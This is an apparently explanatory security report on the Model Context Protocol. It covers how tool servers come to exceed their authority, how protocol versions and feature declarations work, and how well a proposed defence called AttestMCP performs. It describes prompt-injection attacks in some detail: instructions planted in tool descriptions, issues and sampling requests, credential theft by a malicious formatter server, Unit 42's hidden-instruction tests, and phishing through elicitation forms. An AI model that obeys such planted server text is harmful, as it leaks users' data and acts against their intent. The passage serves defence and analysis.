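# Permission boundaries in the Model Context Protocol: how tool servers come to exceed their authority, and how they can be held to it

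## The protocol, its parties and the boundary between them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside programs that supply data or carry out actions. For example, a coding assistant can use MCP to read files, search an issue tracker or query a database through connectors that somebody else wrote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched the protocol on 25 November 2024. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had created it to reduce duplicated work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that every new data source needed its own custom connector. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "M × N integration problem" for developers connecting M models to N data sources. With a shared protocol, developers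 on each side need to do the integration work only once.

An MCP connector is a program that can take actions, and the person who installs it has at least a rough idea of what it should be allowed to do. Most of the security trouble with MCP comes from connectors that can do more than that.

### Governance and use

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The foundation's governing board decides on budget, members and new projects, while the protocol's own maintainers keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The lead maintainers, currently Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, make the final decisions. Each revision of the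 specification is named by its date. In November 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced two releases a year, with the next planned for 30 March 2027, so the revision of 28 July 2026 is still current.

Use has grown quickly, though the figures are rough. In December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software. By July 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million, and the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put them close to half a billion across its four main kits. Download counts include repeat downloads by build machines, so they are a better guide to growth than to the number of users. Anthropic's directory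 of servers for Claude grew from over 75 entries to over 950 in the same period. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code had adopted the protocol by the end of 2025.

### The parties and what a server offers

The host is the application the user works in. It runs the language model and manages connections to servers, which are programs or network services. For each connection, the host creates a client, a component that uses the protocol to communicate with exactly one server.

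This report is mostly about tools, which are functions that a server offers. Each tool has a name, a text description and a schema that formally specifies its inputs. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model may discover and call them based on its own reading of the situation. Servers can also offer resources, which are pieces of addressable data such as a log file, and prompts, which are message templates for the user to pick. Gaire and colleagues give the example of a "Git Commit" prompt that collects the latest code changes and asks the model for a message describing them. Resources and prompts only supply text, but the model reads that text, and it affects which tools the model calls.

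Consider a developer whose coding assistant connects to three servers:

- A file server, which the developer installed so that the assistant could read and edit the files of one project folder. It should touch nothing outside that folder.
- An issue-tracker server, which holds a token (a digital credential) that lets it act on the tracker in the developer's name. The developer wants it to read this project's issues and to post a comment when asked. The same token also opens the developer's private projects.
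- A text-formatting server by a third party whom the developer does not know. It should take in a passage of text and return it tidied. It needs no files, credentials or network access for that.

The file server and the formatter run on the developer's own machine. The issue-tracker server is a service on the internet.

### One tool call, from request to answer

Suppose the developer types: "Summarise issue 214." Under the revision of 28 July 2026 the request travels as follows.

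1. The clients have already asked the three servers for their lists of tools. The host puts the names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context, the body of text that the model reads before it responds.
2. The host adds the developer's request and runs the model. The model returns a structured request to call the issue tracker's reading tool with the number 214.
3. The host checks this request against its own policy and may ask the developer to approve it.
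4. The client for the issue tracker sends a message in JSON-RPC, a plain text format for calling a function in another program. The message carries the method `tools/call`, the tool's name, its arguments, the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports.
5. The server uses its token to fetch the issue from the tracker and sends the text back.
6. The host adds that text to the context and runs the model again. The model writes the summary, or asks for another call.

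Earlier revisions required an initial handshake. Under the revision of 25 November 2025, according to Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates*, a client connecting over HTTP first sent an `initialize` message, received a session identifier and attached it to every later message. The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and the session, so each request is now self-contained.

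By design, the issue-tracker server saw one tool call and none of the conversation around it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the host enforces this separation. The model's context, however, holds the formatter's tool description, the text of issue 214 and the contents of any project file it has opened. The separation therefore applies to messages between programs, but it does not stop text supplied by one server from affecting the model's calls to another.

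### Local and remote servers

The Model Context Protocol's transport *Overview* (2026) specifies that a message means the same thing whichever transport, or channel, carries it. What a server can do besides answering messages depends heavily on where it runs.

In the original design, one desktop application talked to one server process on the same machine (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The stdio transport still works this way. The client launches the server as a child process, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output, one message per line. A child process ordinarily runs under the account of the user who started the parent. Unless something confines it, the formatter can open every file the developer can open and connect to any address the developer's machine can reach, all without sending an MCP message. According to the glossary of the software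 vendor Zuplo, local servers also take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings passed at launch, rather than through the protocol's authorisation procedure.

A remote server is an independent process that may serve many clients, and it receives each message as a separate HTTP request. It has no direct access to the developer's disk. Its authority consists of what clients send it, the credentials it holds and whatever its text can get the model to do. Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that a remote operator, unlike the author of a local package, can change a tool's description at any time without the user doing anything. A local server changes when the user installs an update, which gives the user a chance to inspect the change, though Schneider thinks few people do.

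The two categories overlap, because a server on the user's own machine can also listen for HTTP. This exposes it to DNS rebinding, in which a web page open in the user's browser bypasses the browser's restrictions and communicates with programs on the same machine. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to check the header that states where a request came from, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the machine itself. The maintainers also plan to let local servers use the HTTP message format over standard streams, according to *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). This would make the transports more alike and simplify the software, but it would not change the difference in privileges.

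### The permission boundary and how servers cross it

Here, a party's authority is whatever it can cause to happen through its process privileges, credentials, network access and influence on the model. The permission boundary is the line between the authority a user or operator meant to grant a server and the authority the server can exercise. In the developer's set-up, the two differ even without an attack. The formatter should have no access to files, but it can access any file the developer can. The issue-tracker server should work on one project, but it holds a token for all of them.

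The protocol does not close this gap by itself. Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, in the revision of 25 November 2025, calls for hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The July 2026 revision likewise recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Enforcement falls to the host, and Gaire and colleagues describe approval there as the primary and often the only line of defence. This defence is narrow because the host can stop step 3 of the call above but cannot see what a server does with a call after receiving it, or what a local process does between calls.

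Servers come to act beyond the boundary in three ways, and they differ in who is at fault.

A malicious server obtains data or access that no one granted it. The formatter might copy the developer's credentials from disk while formatting text. It might instead include an instruction in its tool description that makes the model fetch the credentials through the file server and send them to the formatter as "text to format". Gaire and colleagues also describe people who publish a harmless server and change its tool definitions after others have installed it.

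An honest server may be misdirected. Anyone who can file an issue on the developer's project can write text that the model will later read. The model may follow that text as though the developer had typed it, and have the issue-tracker server copy something from a private project into a public comment. The server works correctly throughout, and its token permits every step. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate authority for a party that lacks it. Misdirection doesn't require an attacker. Red Hat warns that a model may treat an action as appropriate when the user never intended it.

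A faulty server fails to enforce its own limits. The file server is supposed to refuse any path outside the project folder, but the code that checks paths may have a bug. If it accepts a path that only appears to be inside the folder, the assistant can read and edit files that the developer believed were out of reach.

Gaire and colleagues divide the field differently, into security threats, which involve an adversary, and safety hazards, which do not. They add that the two overlap, since a planted document can mislead a model about what it may delete. Dividing cases by fault has a practical advantage here, because each case calls for a different remedy. Vetting the author helps against the malicious formatter but not with the issue tracker, whose author is blameless. Repairing the path check helps only the file server. Real attacks can combine these cases. For example, a planted issue might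 lead the model to request a file that only a faulty check would release.

A malicious client may also try to get from a server what its user never approved. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes an attack on proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to a third-party service. If the proxy uses one fixed identity with that service, and the user's browser still holds a record of having approved that identity, a hostile client can obtain an authorisation code without the user's proper consent. A web page that reaches a local server by DNS rebinding is also a hostile client. Servers have little information with which to tell clients apart. Under the July 2026 revision, clients should state their name with each request, but each client supplies its own name, and Schneider observes that protocol messages do not inherently identify the user behind a request.

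### Five revisions

What a server or client can do depends partly on which revision of the protocol it implements. Each of the five revisions so far includes at least one change relevant to security.

| Revision | A change that bears on security |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | First version. Hosts can start servers as processes on the user's machine. |
| 2025-03-26 | An authorisation specification covers servers reached over HTTP. |
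| 2025-06-18 | HTTP requests name their protocol version in a header, so a server can tell which rules apply. |
| 2025-11-25 | The specification discourages an option by which a server, when asking for a run of the host's model, could request context from all connected servers. |
| 2026-07-28 | The handshake and sessions disappear. Every request carries its own version and list of supported features. |

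Programs already in use keep following the old revision until someone updates them. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) tells clients that support both old and new versions to test which kind of server they have started, and to fall back to the old handshake if it does not answer as a new one would. Features that the July 2026 revision deprecated stay in the specification for at least twelve months, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. A weakness that depends on the older rules can therefore remain after those rules are replaced, for as long as the host and the server both accept the older version.

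## Declared features and granted authority

The old handshake and the self-contained requests that replaced it both carry a list of what the specification calls capabilities. These are the parts of the protocol that a program supports, not permissions as the word suggests, so a local server can keep to its list and still read every file the developer can.

### Two meanings of "capability"

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it. Open files in Unix-like operating systems come close to this. When a program opens a file, the operating system checks the program's permissions and returns a number, the file descriptor, which points to an entry in a table the system keeps. The program uses this number to read the file. It can also pass the open file to another program, which can then read it even if it did not have permission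 to open it. A program cannot gain access to a new file by making up a number, because the table has no entry for that number. In a system designed entirely around capabilities, a program starts with no access and can use only the references that another party has given it.

Such a system would suit the developer's text formatter. The host would pass the formatter only text, so it would have no reference to the developer's credentials file and could not open the file.

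An MCP capability, or declared feature, is a statement by a client or server that it supports some optional part of the protocol. A server declares `tools` to indicate that it will answer requests to list and call tools. The declaration does not describe what those tools do. The file server, the issue tracker and the formatter would all declare `tools` in the same words, and so would a server whose only tool ran any command it received. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) gives only one option for `tools`, which indicates whether the server will announce changes to its list. The entry has no standard place to name a folder, a project or a network address.

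### The opening handshake, up to the revision of 25 November 2025

Under the older revisions, the two sides exchange their declarations once, at the start of a connection:

1. The client sends an `initialize` request with the protocol version it wants to use, the features it supports, and its own name and version number.
2. The server replies with a protocol version, its own features and its own name. It may add written instructions for the client.
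3. The client confirms with a short notification, and normal operation begins.

The features differ by side.

| Feature | Who declares it | What the declaration means |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Client | It can tell the server which directories or files to work within |
| Sampling | Client | It accepts requests to run the host's language model on text the server supplies |
| Elicitation | Client | It accepts requests to ask the user for information or confirmation |
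| Tools, resources, prompts | Server | It offers functions, data or message templates |
| Logging | Server | It sends structured log messages |
| Completions | Server | It can suggest values for arguments |
| Tasks, experimental features | Either | It supports long-running requests or non-standard additions |

Sampling and elicitation are client features because the client carries them out. A server that uses sampling checks whether the client has declared support for it and declares nothing itself. The revision of 26 March 2025 already required clients to declare support for sampling (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

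After the handshake, both parties must use only the protocol version and features they negotiated. An honest server will follow this rule, but a malicious one can send any message, and the outcome then depends on how the client's code responds.

### Declarations in every request, from 28 July 2026

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol moved the client's version and feature list into each request. Under the protocol, a server must reject a request that lacks either one, and must not fill in the missing information from an earlier request on the same connection.

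This gives the host finer control. Under the older revisions, a host could offer sampling to one server and withhold it from another, since each server has its own client. Now each offer applies to a single request, so a client can also offer elicitation when it calls the issue tracker's commenting tool and leave it out when it calls the reading tool.

Servers declare their features through a new method, `server/discover`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), every server must implement it, and its reply lists the server's protocol versions, features and name, along with optional guidance for the language model. Clients do not have to call it. They can call a tool directly and handle any error, so a client may use a server without seeing its feature list.

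The revision also changed how a server requests input from the client. Previously, a server could send the client its own request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), it must instead answer a client's request with a result that says more input is needed and contains the server's sampling, elicitation or roots request. The client gathers the answers and attaches them when it repeats the original request. A server may reply this way only when the client has called a tool, read a resource or fetched a prompt.

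### What backs a declaration, and what happens without one

The protocol does not verify that a declaration is true. For most features, a false declaration does little harm because it soon becomes apparent to the other side. A server that falsely declares `tools` has no tools to list, and a client that falsely offers sampling will fail when a server requests it.

The July 2026 revision sets different rules for servers and clients that try to use an undeclared feature. If a server needs a client feature that the request did not declare, it must return an error that names the missing feature. It must not include a request for that feature in its reply. If a client calls a method over HTTP that the server does not implement, the server must answer that it cannot find the method.

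A client may also receive a sampling request without having declared support for sampling. The client requirements in *Multi Round-Trip Requests* do not include refusing such a request. They require a client that receives requests for input to construct that input before it retries. The document also warns servers not to assume that clients will comply, so a client is free to drop the exchange. A client with no sampling code cannot fulfil the request anyway. The risk arises when a host has working sampling code but hides the feature from servers it distrusts. If that code answers every request without checking what the client declared, hiding the feature does not stop those servers from using it.

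The July 2026 revision contains one value with some of the properties of a security capability. A server that asks for more input may attach a `requestState`, a string that the client must send back unchanged. The client could tamper with the string, so if it influences what the server will allow, the server must protect it with a cryptographic check and reject any altered copy. The specification also recommends tying the string to one authenticated user and one original request, and giving it a short expiry time. A feature list doesn't have or need these protections because it grants no authority.

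### Older versions and self-chosen names

The client and server also have to agree on a protocol version, and an attacker can exploit this. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) uses "modern" for the July 2026 revision and its successors, "legacy" for the handshake revisions, and "dual-era" for software that supports both. A dual-era client falls back to the legacy handshake when its first request gets no modern answer. With a local server, it falls back after an unrecognised error, or if `server/discover` gets no reply within a reasonable time. With a remote server, it falls back after a "bad request" reply with an empty or unrecognised body.

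Anyone who can interfere with the first reply can therefore make the client use the older rules. A malicious server can do this by behaving like an old one, and so can an intermediary that can alter the traffic, such as a compromised proxy that decrypts it. The effect can last, because the specification advises clients to remember the result and allows them to keep it across restarts. For a local server, they remember it for as long as the process runs, and for a remote server, they remember it by address. Clients test again only if the remembered result later fails, which may never happen with a dual-era server because it still accepts the old handshake.

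The attacker's gain is limited. The HTTP transport in the revisions from March to November 2025 let servers send their own requests on an open stream, so a malicious server regains that ability. It also avoids some of the newer checks on message headers, but it gets no additional files or tokens.

In many cases, no attack is needed for a session to run under the older rules. *Protocol versions*, part of Model Context Protocol's documentation for its TypeScript development kit, describes three client settings. The default uses the old handshake and doesn't check for anything newer. An automatic setting checks for the July 2026 revision and falls back if necessary. The third setting pins the client to that revision and never falls back. Servers built with the kit also have to opt in to the revision, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. A host that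 relies on the newer rules should therefore pin the version, although it then can't connect to older servers.

Version negotiation among the older revisions has a similar weakness. The client proposes a version, and a server that doesn't support it answers with another. This should be the newest version the server supports, but the client cannot check that. If the client doesn't support the version offered, it should disconnect. An ordinary bug can look just like a downgrade, as pgEdge's *mcp spec compliance* shows. The database company's server originally answered every handshake with the November 2024 revision, whatever the client had requested. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex refused the connection because that revision predates the HTTP transport it was using, but a less strict client would have continued under the oldest rules. pgEdge then changed the server to offer the newest handshake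 revision it supports that is no newer than the one requested.

Names are weaker still, because servers and clients supply their own and the protocol doesn't verify them. Under the Model Context Protocol, names are meant for display, logging and debugging, and should not be used for security decisions. If a host stored the developer's approvals under the name "file server", any server that gave that name would inherit them. The host would do better to attach approvals to something it can check, such as the program it launched or the web address whose certificate it verified.

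### The argument that a server can escalate

The best-known criticism of this arrangement goes further. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, argue that MCP lets a server gain powers after the handshake that it never declared. They consider an attacker who controls one server among several and can plant text in data that servers retrieve, but who cannot alter the model or the host. Their argument runs:

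1. During the handshake, each server declares its features.
2. The server makes this declaration itself, and the client has no authoritative source to check it against.
3. The specification does not require anyone to enforce the declarations message by message.
4. A server that declared only resources can therefore send a sampling request later and put text of its choosing in front of the host's model.
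5. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the powers its job requires.

Maloyan and Namiot rest their argument on an example that misreads the negotiation. They print a server's reply that lists `sampling` next to `tools` and `resources`, as if a server had to claim sampling before using it, but the client declares sampling. A server that has declared only resources may therefore send a sampling request to a client that offered the feature, but it breaks the rules if the client did not offer it, whatever the server declared. It is also unclear which text they analysed. They cite "v1.0, December 2024", but the protocol identifies its versions by date, and its first revision is dated 5 November 2024.

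Nobody verifies a server's declarations, but the consequences are limited because declarations grant no authority, so a server gains none by making a false one.

The Model Context Protocol's revision of 25 November 2025 requires both parties to use only negotiated features. But the rule applies to the sender, so a malicious server can break it by sending sampling requests when sampling was not declared. A client that answers those requests would allow the attack.

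Since the July 2026 revision, a server can send a sampling request only when the client calls one of its tools or fetches something from it. The client's call or fetch includes its latest declaration of the features it supports. The revision also deprecated sampling, though the feature will keep working until a later revision removes it. A malicious server can still include a request for an undeclared feature in its reply, so a careful client has to check each request against what it declared.

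More broadly, in every revision, a server can do things it never declared, because its declarations were never a limit on it. The formatter can misuse the developer's account without a sampling request, because it can read the credentials file without sending any message that a client could check against a list of declared features.

### Measuring the effect of the protocol

Maloyan and Namiot also tried to measure how much MCP itself adds to the danger. Other researchers had tested language-model agents against prompt injection, in which a model follows text in data or tool metadata as though it were an instruction from the user. Those tests connected the tools directly to the model. Maloyan and Namiot built a framework called ProtoAmp that wraps the same tool functions in MCP servers, so that they could run the same attack with and without MCP.

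The researchers used 847 attack scenarios, of which they adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing attack collections, and wrote 137 specifically for MCP. Four of the five servers handled files, Git repositories, a database and Slack messages, and the fifth was built to probe unusual protocol behaviour. The researchers tested three models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For the baseline, the models called the same functions directly, without MCP. The injected text and prompting stayed the same, and the researchers added delays to the baseline to match MCP's, which had a median of 12.4 milliseconds for local servers and 23.7 milliseconds for HTTP.

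The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal.

| Type of attack | Direct calls | Through MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Injection through sampling | not applicable | 67.2% | – |
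| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise this as an increase of "23–41%". These are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest of the three differences.

Attacks succeeded more often as the number of servers grew, from 47.8% of the time with a single compromised server to 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The attack also spread to the work of other servers in 34.2% of cases with two servers and 72.4% with five. This trend is plausible even if the exact figures are off, because each extra server adds tools that an injected instruction can reach.

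Sampling attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% against GPT-4o and 72.1% against Llama 3.1. Between 42.1% and 61.2% of them extracted sensitive content from the context, and between 31.7% and 44.6% had an effect that lasted into later sessions. None of the three hosts examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) marked text from a sampling request so that users could tell it apart from their own.

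A further test varied how far the host allowed data to flow between servers.

| Flow between servers | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed when the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding data to pass between servers stopped most attacks, but also about a third of the legitimate work that had succeeded without restrictions. Some jobs, such as reading a configuration file and then querying the database it names, need to pass data from one server to another. A lighter measure, telling the model never to do so without the user's confirmation, was much less effective, reducing attack success from 61.3% to 47.2%.

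It is unclear what caused the difference from the baseline, which weakens these results as evidence. The model receives only the text that the host puts into its context, not the JSON-RPC messages. If the tools, the injected text and the prompting were the same in both conditions, the model should have received much the same input, yet planted instructions worked about 50% more often through MCP. Maloyan and Namiot do not explain this. They attribute the large difference for attacks between servers to MCP's lack of isolation, but ordinary function calls also share a single context. The way the wrapped tools presented their text may have produced part of the effect, and the study does not separate this from the effect of the protocol.

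The overall figures also don't match the rows above them. Attacks that spread between servers are the only type with a baseline below the overall 26.4%, so they must make up a sizable share of the scenarios behind that average. They also have the highest MCP rate of the three types with a baseline. Any mix of the three that averages 26.4% with direct calls averages at least about 53.4% through MCP, and adding sampling attacks raises the figure. The reported 52.8% is therefore slightly too low. Maloyan and Namiot don't give the number of scenarios for each attack type, so readers cannot tell whether the two totals cover different mixes or contain an error.

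They also compare their results with earlier published ones. InjecAgent had reported success rates of 24% to 48% against GPT-4, and its attacks reached 51.2% through MCP. AgentDojo's attacks had succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agent, and reached 38.7% through MCP. The old and new measurements used different models, so the comparison adds little evidence. They list a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, at 47.3% through MCP, but the original figure is a safety score, on which higher is better.

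The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that models of 2024 often followed planted instructions when several tool servers shared one context, and that restricting flows between the servers helped. Supporting the claim that MCP doubles the danger would require a baseline that isolates the cause. The rates also do not carry over to the models that hosts run in late 2026.

### AttestMCP

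Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to the protocol, AttestMCP, that would add the proof they find missing. It has four main parts.

- **Signed feature certificates.** A certificate authority signs a statement that names a server, lists the features it may use and gives an expiry date. The makers of hosts, such as Anthropic or Cursor, would run these authorities and recognise one another's certificates. A commercial publisher would prove that it controls its web domain. An open-source author would prove control of an account at a package registry and go through an identity check.
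- **Authenticated messages.** Each message carries a code computed from its content with a secret key, which ties the content to the server's identity. A timestamp and a random number that the client accepts only once stop an attacker from recording a message and sending it again.
- **Origin tags.** Each sampling request names the server it came from, so that the host can distinguish it from the user's own words.
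- **Isolation.** Data passes from one server to another only with the user's explicit approval.

If a server has no certificate, a client could accept it with a warning, ask the user, or reject it. Once a server has presented valid credentials, the client warns if they later disappear, which addresses downgrades that an intermediary could force. If a publisher's account were compromised, the certificate authorities would aim to revoke its certificate within four hours. The median delay per message was 8.3 milliseconds when the client had to validate the certificate and 2.4 milliseconds when it had already done so. Users would hardly notice this delay, because language models typically take at least half a second to respond.

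Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. With it, planted instructions succeeded 18.4% of the time, manipulated tool responses 14.2%, attacks between servers 8.7% and sampling attacks 11.3%.

The 8.7% success rate reported for attacks between servers does not match AttestMCP's default design. By default, AttestMCP asks the user before data crosses from one server to another, and 31.7% of attacks succeeded under that setting in the isolation test. The 8.7% is exactly the result for forbidding the flow. If the evaluation used that strict setting, the task completion rate that applies is the 61.8% measured there, not the 87.4% that Maloyan and Namiot cite for the default. If it used the default, the improvement from 31.7% to 8.7% is unexplained. Replacing 8.7% with 31.7% would raise the overall attack success rate by 2.3 percentage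 points for every 10% of scenarios that were attacks between servers.

The 12.4% total is also inconsistent with the results for the four attack types. Any mix of them that averages 52.8% without the defence averages at least about 13.8% with it. The true average might still be a large improvement, but readers can't calculate it from the published numbers.

Maloyan and Namiot's measurements also rest on the assumption that users read approval requests carefully, though they acknowledge that people who see many requests may click "Allow" out of habit. They did not test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and tried to evade it.

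### What a certificate can establish

A valid feature certificate shows that an authority signed a specific statement about a server and that the statement has not expired. If the authority did its checks, the certificate also links the server to a domain or registry account. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of the 127 MCP server installation guides they surveyed had readers run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. A certificate would let a client detect that someone had swapped the publisher, and revocation would let the authority withdraw trust in a server for many users at once.

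A certificate would help less against look-alike names, which they put first among the routes by which malicious servers reach users. Someone who registers a package under a nearly identical name controls that account and could obtain a genuine certificate for it. The identity check might discourage this, but the user would still have to notice that the package is the wrong one.

A certificate cannot show how a server behaves. Suppose all three of the developer's servers held a certificate for `tools`. The formatter could still read the credentials file, because the certificate has no effect on its process. The issue tracker would still deliver an instruction planted by a stranger, correctly signed. The file server's path check would still be faulty. Maloyan and Namiot accept part of this, listing a server that has valid credentials and serves malicious content among AttestMCP's limits. They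 attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to instructions in content that a server had legitimately retrieved.

AttestMCP's certificate resembles a capability in the security sense, since it is hard to forge and lists what its holder may do. However, it permits only certain kinds of message, and it limits a server only if the client refuses the others. For example, a client could refuse sampling requests from any server whose certificate does not list sampling. This would be a new permission with a real effect, but a host can already apply the same rule using its own list.

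Most of the measured protection probably came from the parts that need no certificates. In the isolation test, forbidding flows between servers produced the full reduction to 8.7% without any signatures. Origin tags also need little cryptography, because the host can already identify the connection a sampling request arrived on. Maloyan and Namiot anticipate this objection and reply that the attack is possible when the specification leaves labelling to hosts. None of the three hosts they examined labelled these requests, which supports their point. But a one-line requirement that hosts show where a sampling request came from could fix this without a certificate authority.

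## Requests that servers send back to clients

In most MCP exchanges, the client sends a request and the server responds. Sampling, elicitation and roots reverse these roles, letting a server request, respectively, output from the host's language model, an answer from the user or a list of directories. These requests have legitimate uses, but a host that grants one gives the server information or model access it did not have before.

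The July 2026 revision protects users unevenly across the three features. The table draws on Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, *Elicitation* (2026) and *Roots* (2026).

| Feature | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The client keeps within the output length that the server sets. | A person can see, edit and deny the request, and review the output. The client limits how often a server may ask. |
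| Elicitation | The client shows which server is asking and lets the user decline. The user can edit a form before sending it, and must agree before a web page opens. | The client makes clear what the server wants and why, and warns about suspicious web addresses. |
| Roots | The client shares only directories with appropriate permissions, and checks their paths. | The client asks the user before sharing. The server stays inside the directories. |

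### Sampling

Suppose the text formatter has no language model of its own. Its author could write fixed rules for tidying text or pay a provider for a model, but with sampling the formatter can borrow the developer's:

1. The developer asks the assistant to tidy a passage, and the client calls the formatter's tool.
2. The formatter replies with a sampling request. This contains messages for the model, a maximum output length and, if the formatter wants one, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first).
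3. The host runs its model on the request. If it follows the recommendations, it shows the developer the request first.
4. The client sends the output to the formatter, which returns the tidied passage as the result of the original call.

The formatter needs no account with a model provider, and the run counts against the developer's quota. Because the formatter writes the messages, it can also send requests unrelated to formatting. The developer can catch this only if the host displays the whole request, which no revision of the protocol so far requires.

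The client must respect the maximum output length, but this does little for the developer because the server sets it. To protect its user's quota, a host has to set a lower limit of its own. The host has more freedom over the model, which it ultimately chooses, and the server's system prompt, which it may change or ignore.

A server can also use the `includeContext` field in a sampling request to ask for context. The default value adds none, while `allServers` asks the client to include context from every connected server. In the developer's set-up, that could add the text of a private issue to the model's context. The formatter could include an instruction in its message for the model to repeat that text, and would then receive the output. This would let the formatter get around the rule that servers should not see one another's data.

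The client may ignore the field without telling the server. Since November 2025, the maintainers have also discouraged the two values that request context. The proposal behind that change made context a separate feature for clients to declare, and called for an error when a server requests context that the client has not offered.

The same proposal let servers attach tools to a sampling request. The model picks a tool, the client passes that choice to the server, and the server runs the tool and sends the result in another sampling request. These tools exist only for that request, so the formatter cannot use the file server's tools this way. But the formatter can keep the host's model running for many rounds, and a limit on the number of rounds is again only a recommendation.

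### Unit 42's tests of sampling

Researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious server could do with sampling. They assumed that the user had already installed the server and that the host, the client and the model all worked correctly.

They built their server from Anthropic's "everything" server, a demonstration program that exercises all the protocol's features, and gave it one plausible tool, a code summariser. The host was a widely used coding assistant that supports sampling; they chose not to name it. In each of three attacks, the user asked for a summary of a source file and the server added hidden instructions to the prompt it sent back for sampling.

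- **Spent quota.** The server told the model to write a fictional story after the summary. The model produced about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense. The user saw only the summary, because this host condensed tool output before displaying it. The story appeared in the server's console output, where few users would look.
- **Lasting instructions.** The server had the model include an instruction in its answer. The answer became part of the conversation, and the assistant then followed the instruction in later replies. The researchers used a harmless one, to talk like a pirate.
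- **An unrequested tool call.** The server had the model call a tool that wrote the answer to a file on the user's machine. The answer did mention the file, but in the middle of the summary, where a user could easily miss it.

The first attack depends most on sampling, because without it a server has no direct way to run the host's model on a prompt of its choosing. In the second, the server could have put the same instruction in an ordinary tool result. In the third, the malicious server itself supplied the file-writing tool. A local server running under the user's account could have written that file without the model, so the test shows that the model will make a call nobody asked for, but not that the server gained new access. Unit 42 points out that the tool could equally come from another server. A remote summariser that got the model to use the developer's file server would have gained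 much more access than it had before.

The researchers tested one host and reported no success rates. They acknowledge that the first attack stayed hidden because of how that host displays results, and that other hosts may show more. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, most sampling attacks succeeded against models from 2024, which at least suggests that the problem was not limited to one product.

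Unit 42 recommends scanning requests for signs of injection, such as encoded text or phrases that assign the model a new role, but an attacker can reword a prompt to avoid a known pattern. Unit 42's other suggestions do not depend on recognising the wording: token limits for each type of operation, a cap on how often a server may sample, no access to the conversation history, and the user's explicit approval before any tool runs.

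### Elicitation

Elicitation has two modes.

In form mode, the server sends a message and a description of the fields it wants, and the client turns these into a form. The fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list. The user accepts, declines or dismisses the form, and the client reports the choice to the server.

The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from using a form to ask for passwords, access tokens, payment credentials or other secrets, though they may ask for names and email addresses. The ban relies on the server to comply, so a malicious formatter can ignore it and ask for "your tracker token, to continue". A client may have trouble catching this, because a field for a token is an ordinary text field and only its label shows what it is for. The developer's best protection is the required notice of which server is asking, since a formatter has no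 need for a tracker token.

Confirmations can mislead in a similar way. The server writes the question, and nothing forces it to do what the question describes. A form might ask "Tidy 3 files?" before the server deletes them. The server can also supply default answers, which the client should pre-fill, so a confirmation box may appear with "yes" already selected. A host should therefore never treat an accepted form as its own permission check. The host has already allowed the tool call by the time the form appears.

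URL mode, added in the revision of 25 November 2025, is for secrets that servers may not request through forms. The server sends a web address, and the user enters the password or payment details on that page, so they never pass through the client or the model. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and must not fetch anything from it in advance. It must also open the page so that neither the client nor the model can read what the user types. It should highlight the domain and warn about addresses with lookalike characters. A malicious server can still send the user to a fraudulent page, but these measures give the user a chance to notice the wrong domain.

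An honest server can also expose its users through URL mode. Suppose the issue-tracker server needs its users' permission to reach their accounts at a separate code-hosting service:

1. An attacker with an account on the tracker server calls a tool that needs the code-hosting service. The server creates an authorisation link and sends it to the attacker's client.
2. The attacker does not open the link but sends it to the developer, who uses the same server.
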